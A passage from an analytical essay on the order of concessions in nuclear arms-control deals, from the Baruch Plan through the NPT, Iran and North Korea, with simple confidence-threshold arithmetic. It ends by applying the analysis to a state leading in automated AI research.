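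Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They reason that a state with perfect information about its opponent would be no slower to respond to cheating than if it had never signed. This is plausible for a leader that still has its weapons, but less so for one that has destroyed them and would have to rebuild before responding. The result is therefore more reassuring if the rival is bound first than if the leader is.

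Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, but it was also trying to have him overthrown. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the programmes also protected him, and the CIA had got its people into earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits mostly at sites like these, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Many writers instead explain the obstruction as Saddam's attempt to make Iran think he still had such weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for this.

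Inspection can also expose weakness. In the early 1930s British officials opposed inspection of their forces partly because it would show how few supplies they had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's ability to defend it. American officials had a similar reason in 1946 to keep quiet about the size of their atomic stockpile.

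Both Cold War governments came to recognise the problem. A 1951 CIA estimate, described in an appendix by Coe and Vaynman, found that protecting American secrets and forcing the Soviet Union to disclose its own were "largely contradictory" aims. A 1963 paper prepared for the American disarmament agency concluded that the main Soviet objection to inspection was military, because access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information". American analysts therefore took this Soviet fear seriously, although American diplomats often treated it as an excuse. Both documents are later than the Baruch Plan, and there is much less evidence of what Soviet officials said among themselves.

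Inspection is most dangerous while the inspecting side still has the weapons to exploit what it learns. The Soviet government made this argument at the United Nations in 1959 and suggested that inspection expand in step with disarmament. That would have made inspection safer for the Soviet Union, but the early disarmament would have been inspected only lightly, when the Americans had the most reason to worry about cheating.

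An impartial inspector could in principle tell each government only whether the other was complying. Baruch's Authority might have done this, but the Soviet physicist Skobeltsyn expected it to be American in practice, and the CIA's later activity in Iraq suggests his worry was reasonable. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles solved part of the problem by placing a sensor at a missile factory. It could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. But such a sensor works only at a known factory, and the hardest task in 1946 was to find undeclared plants.

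### How confident the rival has to be

The arithmetic below shows how much trust a rival-first order requires. Its values are illustrative, because nobody in 1946 wrote down such numbers.

Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will complete the deal. Let *D* be the value to the rival of a completed deal, *R* the value of refusing and continuing to race, and *E* the value of having complied and then been let down. If the rival complies, it gets *D* with probability *q* and *E* the rest of the time. It should accept only if

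*qD* + (1 − *q*)*E* ≥ *R*.

As long as *D* is greater than *E*, this is the same as

*q* ≥ (*R* − *E*) / (*D* − *E*).

Suppose the rival values a completed deal at 10, racing at 0, and being let down at −30, because it would have stopped its project and revealed its mines to a country that still has bombs. It would then accept only if *q* is at least 30/40, or 0.75. It would turn down a deal that it thought had a 70 per cent chance of success, even though it much prefers a completed deal to racing.

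| Illustrative case | *D* | *R* | *E* | Lowest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 0 | −30 | 0.75 |
| The deal is worth twice as much | 20 | 0 | −30 | 0.60 |
| The loss is half as large | 10 | 0 | −15 | 0.60 |
| Racing looks more attractive | 10 | 5 | −30 | 0.88 |
| Racing is as good as the deal | 10 | 10 | −30 | 1.00 |

Here, halving the loss from betrayal helps exactly as much as doubling the value of the deal. Baruch spent much of his speech on the benefits of a world without atomic bombs, but reducing what the Soviet Union stood to lose if the plan broke down might have been just as useful.

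In the last row, the rival would need to be certain. If racing were worth any more than the deal, even certainty would not be enough, and changing the order of the steps would not help. This may have been Stalin's situation. Powell (2006) similarly argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the British government went to war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to give him that. Better information does not produce a bargain between governments whose aims are that far apart.

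The estimate *q* depends on more than the honesty of the leader's diplomats. In 1946 it would have included the chance that the Senate ratified the treaty, that the next president kept to it, that a mostly pro-American Commission declared each stage complete, and that no crisis over Germany or Iran intervened. It also depends on what the leader would gain by stopping halfway. If the United States would have been better off keeping its bombs once the Soviet Union was under inspection, a careful Soviet official should have set *q* low even if he thought Baruch was sincere. It is hard to believe anyone in Moscow would have put it near 0.75.

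### How confident the leader has to be

The leader faces the same calculation if it has to disarm first. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival will then accept inspection and obey the treaty. Let *L* be the value to the leader of a completed deal, *K* the value of keeping its lead for as long as it lasts, and *B* the value of having disarmed and been deceived. The leader should accept only if

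*pL* + (1 − *p*)*B* ≥ *K*, or *p* ≥ (*K* − *B*) / (*L* − *B*).

Suppose again that the deal is worth 10 and betrayal −30. The leader is ahead in the race, so its alternative is better than the rival's; let *K* be 4. Then *p* must be at least 34/40, or 0.85. With these numbers, a leader needs more confidence to go first than a rival does, because it has a better position to give up.

Suppose each government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will keep its word. Both prefer the completed deal to the race, and both may be sincere, but neither will go first. Each will also see the other's refusal as a bad sign, which is likely to lower both estimates.

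American officials understood the general idea. The Acheson-Lilienthal report said that adopting its plan would be unwise without "some valid hope" of good faith (text at Atomic Archive). The standard could be that low because the plan let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process. According to the Department of State's notes of the August 1946 meeting, Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's associates, said that nobody could avoid risks during the transition and that the delegation should try to make them "as balanced as possible". He was talking about what to do with the bombs, and nobody at the meeting applied the idea to the risks the Soviet Union would take.

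### What smaller steps change

A woman selling twenty records by post to a stranger has an easier time than one selling a guitar. She can send one record, wait for the money, and send the next. If he stops paying, she loses only one record.

The same thing can happen with weapons. Suppose the rival's first concession is small enough that betrayal would set it back by 5, and that success still leads to the full deal worth 10. With racing still worth 0, *q* must be at least 5/15, or one third, instead of three quarters. If betrayal also sets the leader back by 5, from 4 to −1, the leader needs *p* to be at least 5/11, or about 0.45, instead of 0.85. Two governments that each put the other's reliability at 60 per cent would now both be willing to begin.

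This result depends on several assumptions:

- The leader answers each concession before the next one is due, so the rival's losses do not pile up.
- Each side can quickly see whether the other has done its part.
- After a betrayal, the rival can go back to racing having lost only that one step.
- If the leader honours the first step, the rest of the deal will follow.

The American plan had stages but did not meet the first of these conditions, because most of the important Soviet concessions came before most of the important American ones. Dividing one side's obligations into stages does little good unless the other side's are divided too. If the rival makes six concessions worth 5 each and the leader makes all of its own at the end, the rival still has 30 at stake when it makes its last one.

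The whole deal needs a one-third chance of success, so each step must be more likely to succeed than that. Suppose the exchange takes six equally risky steps, and a betrayal at any of them costs the rival 5. For the whole series to have a one-third chance, each step must be about 83 per cent likely to succeed, compared with the 75 per cent that the rival needed for the single large step. Small steps therefore help if each is safer than a large one. If the main danger is an outside crisis that could strike at any time, as Acheson feared, a longer series leaves more time for one to occur.

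Early steps can also build confidence, though perhaps less than hoped. Fearon points out that a signal is informative only if a less committed government would be unwilling to send it. A government that planned to keep its bombs might still be willing to give up a few tons of uranium first. A concession large enough to show commitment may therefore be too large to risk.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, analyse what happens when neither side can take a concession back. They mention disarmament as an example, because complex weapons may be hard to rebuild. In their model, each of two players chooses how much to cooperate in each period and can never go below the previous level. A player can therefore punish the other only by refusing to make new concessions. If the players conceded everything at once, they would have nothing left to withhold, so cooperation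 has to grow gradually.

Gradual cooperation may also stop short of full cooperation. In one example, each player loses an amount equal to half the square of its own level of cooperation, gains an amount equal to the other's level, and values the next period at 80 per cent of the present one. Full cooperation would be a level of 1. The best path the players can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then to about 0.56, and continues in ever smaller steps towards 0.8, which it never reaches. Near the end, another small joint concession brings almost no further benefit, but each player is still tempted to skip it. The shortfall shrinks as the players become more patient. If anything, the example is too optimistic about 1946, because its two players are identical and can see each other's moves.

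### Concessions that cannot be small

Some concessions are hard to divide. A government can destroy its bombs ten at a time, but it cannot make a plant's location secret again once foreigners have seen it. The rival could open its mines one by one, but if it has only a few good ones, the first visits will reveal most of what matters. If the opening survey would cost the rival 25 after a betrayal, it needs *q* to be at least 25/35, or about 0.71, almost as high as if it had made all its concessions at once. The consultants had good technical reasons for putting the survey first, but that order would have required the Soviet Union to start with one of its least reversible concessions.

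The American stockpile was hard to divide for a different reason. The United States had only a handful of weapons, so it could not have matched a long series of Soviet concessions by giving up bombs alone. It would also have had to offer something like access to its plants or limits on the material they produced.

Cutting from a hundred bombs to ninety changes little, but giving up the last few leaves a country defenceless against an opponent that has secretly kept or built one. The leader may again stand to lose 30 at this final step, and it will then need the same 0.85 as before unless the earlier steps have made it better informed. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a little cheating would matter much less.

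Fearon adds in a footnote that two states have no reason to fight over territory if they can divide it finely enough that each transfer changes the military balance only slightly. War becomes possible when even the smallest practical transfer would change the balance a lot. Powell argues that even when a prize can't be divided, there are bargains both sides prefer to fighting, and the obstacle is that neither can trust the other to keep to one. He finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind all the commitment problems Fearon describes. On this view, the last bomb is hard to give up because doing so shifts so much power at once, and a smaller or slower shift would make it easier.

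The rival may also refuse to take the first step because it doubts the last one. If it expects the leader to keep its final few bombs, honouring the first step leads to a partial arrangement worth, say, 4 instead of a deal worth 10. The rival will then begin only if *q* is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. If it would rather race than live under inspection while the leader alone has bombs, it will not begin at all. The Soviet government could reasonably have felt this way in 1946, when the American delegation had not decided whether to eliminate every bomb.

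### When the schedule outlasts the lead

The calculations so far leave out time. The longer the leader takes to make its concessions, the closer the rival may get to having a bomb anyway.

| Estimate or event | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stimson's estimate of the time to a Soviet bomb, September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 1949 to 1965 |
| The consultants' estimate of when the American position would have changed profoundly, 1946 | 5 to 20 years | 1951 to 1966 |
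| Groves's shortest transition, if it had begun when Baruch spoke in June 1946 | At least 5 years | June 1951 or later |
| First Soviet test | – | August 1949 |

If the consultants' higher estimate had been right, the United States could have completed Groves's five-year schedule about fifteen years before its monopoly ended. Under their lower estimate, the schedule and the monopoly would have ended at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb a little over three years after Baruch's speech, 22 months before Groves's schedule could have ended at the earliest. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty would have lengthened that gap by delaying the start of the schedule.

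A working treaty would have prevented the first Soviet nuclear test and prolonged the American lead, which gave the United States good reason to want it and Stalin good reason to avoid it. He would have given up a bomb he might have had in three years in return for American disarmament that was at least five years away.

Delay makes the rival's condition harder to meet. Suppose each year of delay cuts the deal's value to the rival by 10 per cent, so that a deal worth 10 on completion is worth about 5.9 when completion is five years away. If the rival is exposed from the start, its possible loss is still 30, so the confidence it needs rises from 0.75 to about 0.84. If it also expects to have a bomb soon, so that racing is worth 5, it needs about 0.97.

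If the two sides instead spent those years negotiating, the rival's project would continue, and the leader's promise to give up its monopoly would lose value as the monopoly neared its end. A rival that expects to catch up may therefore prefer long talks to either agreeing or openly refusing. As the lead shrinks, *K* falls, and the leader needs less confidence to go first. In the earlier example, the required confidence drops from 0.85 to 0.75 by the time the lead is worth nothing. The leader becomes more willing to make concessions just as the rival has less reason to offer anything in return.

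Fearon describes a more dangerous outcome, in which a declining state attacks a rising one because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect the rising state ever to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949, although some military thinkers favoured doing so, and Fearon doubts that fear of decline alone caused the First World War.

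He notes that a rising state can reduce the danger by limiting the sources of its new strength. In 1946 this would have meant the Soviet Union restricting its own project, the concession it had most reason not to make first. To make that worth considering, the United States would have had to give up something substantial within the first few years. An American planner could have worked this out without foreseeing the 1949 test, because the consultants' lower estimate already implied that a schedule in which the United States gave up its bombs last might finish too late.

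## What later agreements did about the order of concessions

Later nuclear negotiators also had to settle who would be bound first, and they tried several orders of concessions. The table compares four attempts. The stronger side sometimes used leverage other than its bombs. In negotiations with Iran, for example, the United States and Europe relied mainly on economic sanctions.

| Case | Who was bound first | What inspectors checked before the next step | What the other side gave, and when | How it ended |
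|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-French plan, 1954–55 | All the major powers together | Whether they were ready to supervise the next stage | Cuts in armies alternated with limits on bombs | No treaty; the United States set aside its earlier positions in September 1955 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States without bombs | Their declared nuclear material, though no later step depended on the result | Peaceful technology from the start; disarmament talks with no end date | Still in force, with the disarmament promise unmet |
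| Iran agreement, 2015 | Iran | That Iran had cut back its nuclear programme | Relief from sanctions on the day inspectors confirmed the cuts | The United States left in 2018; Iran then exceeded the limits |
| North Korea, 2005 | Neither side, in principle | The shutdown of its reactor | Fuel oil and diplomatic concessions, step by step | Collapsed by 2009; North Korea kept its bombs |

### Armies against bombs, 1954–55

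By 1954 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and had offered to let a ban and inspection begin at the same time. Britain and France tried to break the deadlock by including armies in the negotiations. The Soviet Union had the larger army and the United States had the larger nuclear arsenal, so each would have to give up some of its main strength.

Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, described their memorandum of 11 June 1954 to the House of Commons, in Hansard's *HC Deb 28 June 1954 vol 529 cc900-5* (1954). It had three phases:

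1. Governments would set up an international control organ and put its inspectors in place.
2. They would make half the agreed cuts in conventional forces and stop making nuclear weapons.
3. They would make the remaining cuts and eliminate their nuclear weapons.

The control organ itself would decide when to move from one stage to the next. According to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955* (Condit 1998), an official American history, no stage could begin until the organ announced that it was ready to enforce that stage. This settled who would judge that a stage was complete, which Baruch's delegation had argued about in private.

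The Soviet delegate first refused to discuss the details of the Anglo-French plan unless the West accepted an immediate, unsupervised ban on using nuclear weapons. But on 30 September, Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that his government would negotiate on the basis of the plan. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes how, in February 1955, the Soviet government went back to demanding the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, then returned to the plan in March.

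By then the dispute over who went first had narrowed to how much of the conventional cuts had to be completed before the elimination of nuclear weapons began. The Western governments wanted all of the cuts completed first, and the Soviet government wanted half. On 19 April Britain and France suggested three-quarters. The United States and Canada withheld their approval until they saw how the Soviet government would respond.

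On 10 May the Soviet government accepted the three-quarters figure. Anthony Nutting, the British delegate, reported in Hansard's *HC Deb 13 June 1955 vol 542 cc270-3* (1955) that it also accepted a single control organ and the Western limits on armed forces, which were between 1 and 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said the whole thing looked "too good to be true".

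The two sides were still far apart on inspection. The West wanted inspectors in place before each stage began, and wanted their report to decide when the next stage could start. Under the Soviet plan, inspectors would arrive as each stage began, and the stages would follow fixed dates. Inspectors would have free access only to sites that governments had agreed to put under control. The Soviets also admitted in their text that a country could make bombs secretly "beyond the reach of international control", which made a promise to eliminate every bomb much less reassuring.

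The Western governments adjourned the talks on 18 May, over Soviet objections, because their leaders were due to meet the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, in Geneva in July. There, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. On 6 September his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every American disarmament position from before the summit, including the limits on armed forces that Moscow had accepted four months earlier.

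A good technical reason to reconsider was that nobody had found a way to determine how much nuclear material a country had already produced, as the Australian delegate said in December in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 806th Meeting* (1955). Stassen had told the National Security Council in May that inspectors could therefore never verify complete nuclear disarmament. He proposed freezing armaments at their existing levels instead. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, noted that a freeze would also preserve American atomic superiority.

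American officials had tactical reasons too. Lodge, in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, urged Stassen in August to keep attention on aerial photography and not let the allies "wriggle away" or the Russians change the subject. In January, according to Condit, the Defense Department had judged that continuing the arms build-up was less risky than any disarmament agreement it was likely to get. It favoured further talks partly to expose the Soviet position to other countries. Eisenhower and Dulles disagreed with the Pentagon and wanted to negotiate, but they too now put inspection first. The Joint Chiefs drew up an inspection plan that needed 35,738 people on the ground and let inspectors see nuclear storage sites only from the outside. They objected when Stassen suggested combining Open Skies with even modest troop cuts.

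In November 1955 the British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, defended the West's position by saying that its offers had always depended on effective control, which the Soviet government had not accepted (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 November 1955 vol 546 cc2300-1*). He was right, and in December Nutting was still asking whether inspectors could enter barracks and arms factories, since nobody could confirm a cut in an army by watching railway stations. But the Western governments could have pressed that question in May, when the Soviet offer was new, and they adjourned the talks instead. Their alternative would have required the Soviet Union to give up much of its secrecy before the United States gave up any weapons.

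The Soviet government soon narrowed its proposals. A Western delegate complained that the Soviet government had dropped nuclear disarmament from its programme altogether (United Nations, 1956). By 1957 both sides were discussing smaller agreements. In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, Stassen offered his Soviet counterpart a partial "first step", with further troop cuts only if the first cut and its inspection succeeded.

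In 1955 the two sides had nearly agreed on the order of the steps, and the alternating schedule had made the Soviet position more flexible. They still failed to reach a deal because inspection was weak and the American government no longer wanted one.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which nearly every country has accepted, binds the states without nuclear weapons first. It distinguishes the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) from all others. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. The first of them to join had 180 days after the treaty came into force in 1970 to begin negotiating their inspection agreements, and another 18 months to bring them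 into effect.

The five do not have to accept inspection, but they promise not to help others get the bomb. All members promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. The treaty sets no date for disarmament, and the other states' compliance never obliges the five to take a particular step. The Soviet Union, which had objected strongly to the order of concessions the United States proposed in 1946, was now one of the states that would disarm last.

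The matching drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the American and Soviet governments presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico asked for a binding article on disarmament, and several countries wanted it to list specific measures, such as an end to nuclear tests. The two governments agreed to add an article but did not accept the list.

Most of the countries that signed had no bomb project to give up. Racing was worth little to them, so under the acceptance condition in the previous section they could accept the treaty even if they thought disarmament was unlikely. The treaty also bound their neighbours, so a country that feared a bomb next door could gain from it even if the five never kept their word on disarmament.

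The United States already offered protection to West Germany, Japan and its other allies, but West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan did not until 1976. Both worried that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. President Lyndon Johnson had tried to address this concern in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors.

The inspections were also much less intrusive than those Baruch had wanted. Inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites, so the treaty was easier to accept because joining revealed few military secrets. It was also easier to cheat. Iraq, a member in good standing, ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but is voluntary.

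Finally, the treaty allows a state to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and it originally guaranteed a term of only 25 years. Italy and West Germany were among the governments that had resisted a permanent commitment.

India, Pakistan and Israel, which valued the bomb more, never joined and built it. The treaty's record therefore looks better than it would if membership had been compulsory. But the treaty also bound some countries that had weapons or weapons programs to give up. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining in 1991, although it did so in secret and for its own political reasons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly because the United States, which protected them, insisted.

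#### What the members gave up in 1995

When the 25 years ran out, the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty permanently or for one or more fixed periods. This was the other members' best chance to press the five. Indonesia and some other non-aligned countries wanted a series of fixed terms, so that the five would have to show progress before each renewal. The United States and its allies wanted a permanent treaty.

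On 11 May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote. In return they got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The principles called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut nuclear arsenals.

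Governments finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Talks on bomb material have made almost no progress, and the Middle East zone does not exist. After 1995 the states without bombs could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. They could still leave it, but that would also free their neighbours to build bombs, so for most of them threatening to leave was not very useful.

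The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. Most of the cuts came from decisions in Washington and Moscow and from treaties between them. Under the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, both countries reduced to equal limits over seven years and inspected each other during the reductions. A matched schedule was workable for two roughly equal powers, but the states without bombs had no schedule to hold the nuclear powers to. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026.

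The unmet promise to disarm has had consequences, though they are hard to measure. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, largely because they were tired of waiting for disarmament. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it. Brazil's government said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would not accept wider inspections until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. The five recognised nuclear powers therefore find it harder to tighten inspections, the part of the bargain they care about most.

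But broken promises on disarmament do not explain all of the treaty's problems. The 2015 review conference failed over the Middle East zone, and Russia blocked the final document in 2022 over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant. North Korea, the only country to announce that it was leaving the treaty, had been cheating for years.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, but it has lasted more than half a century even though its nuclear-armed members never completed their part, disarmament.

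### Iran and the relief that came on the same day

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without bombs, but in 2002 an opposition group revealed that it had been building secret nuclear facilities. The United Nations, the United States and the European Union later imposed heavy sanctions. In July 2015 Iran made a deal with six powers and the EU. In the text, which appears in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), Iran promises never to seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

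The order of the steps is in EEAS's *Annex V*, which the EU's diplomatic service published:

| Milestone | Iran | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Begins preparing to cut back its programme | The EU adopts a regulation ending sanctions and the US president issues waivers, but neither takes effect yet |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirms the cuts; wider inspection begins provisionally | The regulation and waivers take effect simultaneously; most UN sanctions end |
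| Transition Day, due October 2023 | Asks parliament to make wider inspection permanent | The US president asks Congress to repeal the sanctions laws; the EU ends more sanctions |
| Termination Day, due October 2025 | – | The remaining UN measures end |

The dates of the first three milestones are in Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

Iran's nuclear cuts and the sanctions relief were formally simultaneous, but Iran had to do most of the physical work first because inspectors could confirm only what it had already done. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It also took the core out of a reactor that could have produced plutonium and filled the core with concrete.

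Iran had some protection while it carried out its side of the deal. The EU and the United States had already prepared the legal documents for sanctions relief, to take effect once Iran had done so. The IAEA, not the American government, decided whether Iran had finished. In *Resolution 2231*, which endorsed the deal in July 2015, the UN Security Council asked the agency to keep checking Iran's compliance for as long as the commitments lasted.

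The agreement's weakness was that the United States could reverse its concessions faster than Iran could. Iran could reinstall its centrifuges, which were in storage under IAEA seal, but this would take months. An American president could restore sanctions almost immediately, because the waivers only suspended the underlying laws. Both governments had put off their hardest legal step until the same day eight years later, when the United States would ask Congress to repeal those laws and Iran would seek ratification of the Additional Protocol.

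The deal also addressed the veto, a major point of dispute in 1946. If a participant complained of serious Iranian violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block their return. Iran's only recourse if the other side broke its promises was to stop keeping its own.

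#### The withdrawal of 2018

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Trump objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. These were real gaps, but Iran had not promised to fill them. His government then demanded, among other things, that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

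Iran kept within the main limits for another year while the European governments tried, without much success, to protect its trade. From May 2019 it exceeded the limits in stages, saying it would reverse each step if it got the promised relief. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

When President Joe Biden's government tried to revive the deal in 2021, the United States and Iran disagreed about who should go first. After its experience of going first under the original deal, Iran wanted a leader-first order, in which the United States would act first. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said that the United States must lift all its sanctions, and Iran must verify that it had done so, before Iran returned to the limits. Biden refused to lift them first. Iran also asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again,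 which Biden could not give.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further. That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites while Iran and the United States were in the middle of negotiations. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September despite objections from Iran, Russia and China.

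A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" to let inspectors back in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had not visited the sites bombed in June 2025 since those strikes, and that the Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran has reason to hesitate, since inspectors could reveal what survived and so what to bomb next. But without inspections, nobody outside Iran can be sure where its enriched uranium is.

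Negotiators have gone back to trading inspectors' access for sanctions relief. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran to respond to Qatar offer allowing IAEA inspetion* describes a Qatari proposal to return inspectors to Iran in exchange for eased sanctions. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks progress, but nuclear disputes remain* reports some progress but major disagreements. One of the disagreements is over Iran's enriched uranium, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Iran's security chief has insisted that the uranium will not leave the country under any deal with the United States (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In 2015, Iran shipped most of its stock abroad before it received any sanctions relief.

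The schedule worked in 2016, since Iran made the cuts and received the relief when it was due. But the agreement had no way to make the relief last under a president who opposed it. A treaty with Senate approval might have been harder to abandon, but there were never enough votes for one. Iran might have expanded its programme anyway once the limits expired, but the American withdrawal makes that impossible to know.

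### North Korea and "action for action"

In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons and programmes. It made the promise in a joint statement with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The other countries offered energy aid, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. All six agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action".

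The next day North Korea said that it would not dismantle anything until it received a nuclear power reactor. The United States held that talks about a reactor could come only after North Korea had disarmed. The statement had said only that the parties would discuss the reactor "at an appropriate time". North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

A schedule of alternating concessions then worked for a while. In 2007 North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon, readmitted inspectors and received 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It began disabling the plant in return for more oil. In 2008 it handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities and blew up the reactor's cooling tower, and the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. But the two governments could not agree on how to verify the declaration, particularly on whether inspectors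 could take samples. In 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a second bomb.

Small steps worked as long as they concerned a reactor that everyone knew about. They failed when inspectors needed to look for what North Korea had not declared, which had also been the hardest problem in 1946. North Korea had very likely been working on a secret uranium plant during the talks, so its government may never have meant to complete the steps.

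The dispute over who must concede first returned in 2019, when Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Hanoi. Kim offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex in exchange for relief from the most important sanctions, while Trump wanted him to give up the whole nuclear programme. Some American officials had cited Libya as a model, because Muammar Gaddafi let the United States remove his nuclear equipment in 2004 before he received most of his rewards. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

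### When the weaker side agreed to go first

The weaker side went first in two of these cases, and in both it gave up less than Stalin would have in 1946. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not want a bomb badly. Iran kept its scientists and some of its enrichment plants, so it could rebuild if the deal failed. North Korea, by contrast, already had material for bombs and no ally it fully trusted, and it would accept only small steps that it could reverse.

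Pressure also mattered. Sanctions made refusal expensive for Iran, and South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection. But North Korea has endured severe sanctions for years without disarming, so pressure is not enough when a government thinks nuclear weapons keep it in power.

A definite reward, with an impartial body to decide when it was due, seems to have helped in Iran's case. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence that such terms are not required, because its members without nuclear weapons accepted a vague promise of disarmament. They could accept it because they valued the limits on their neighbours and could get civilian nuclear technology much sooner than disarmament.

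It is harder to say what makes such a bargain last, but the stronger side's good faith does not seem to be decisive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though the five recognized nuclear-weapon states fell short on disarmament, while the Iran deal broke down even though sanctions relief arrived on time. The difference is probably that most treaty members still benefited from complying, whereas Iran complied mainly for the relief, which one government could cut off.

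Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and other examples complicate the pattern. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory by 1996, in exchange for compensation and written assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it, but it could not get them back when Russia broke its promise.

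## What a leader in automated AI research would ask for and keep

A government that leads in automating AI research could offer its rival terms much like Baruch's, with the rival accepting inspection and limits first and the leader accepting limits once the inspectors are satisfied. The disadvantage to the rival would depend mainly on how much automation speeds up research and how far ahead the leader is when the inspections begin.

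### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from American companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how well the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, do research. In October the agents completed without human help 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

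The agents' success rate was 79 per cent when they watched training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent when they wrote the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

According to OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the humans. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

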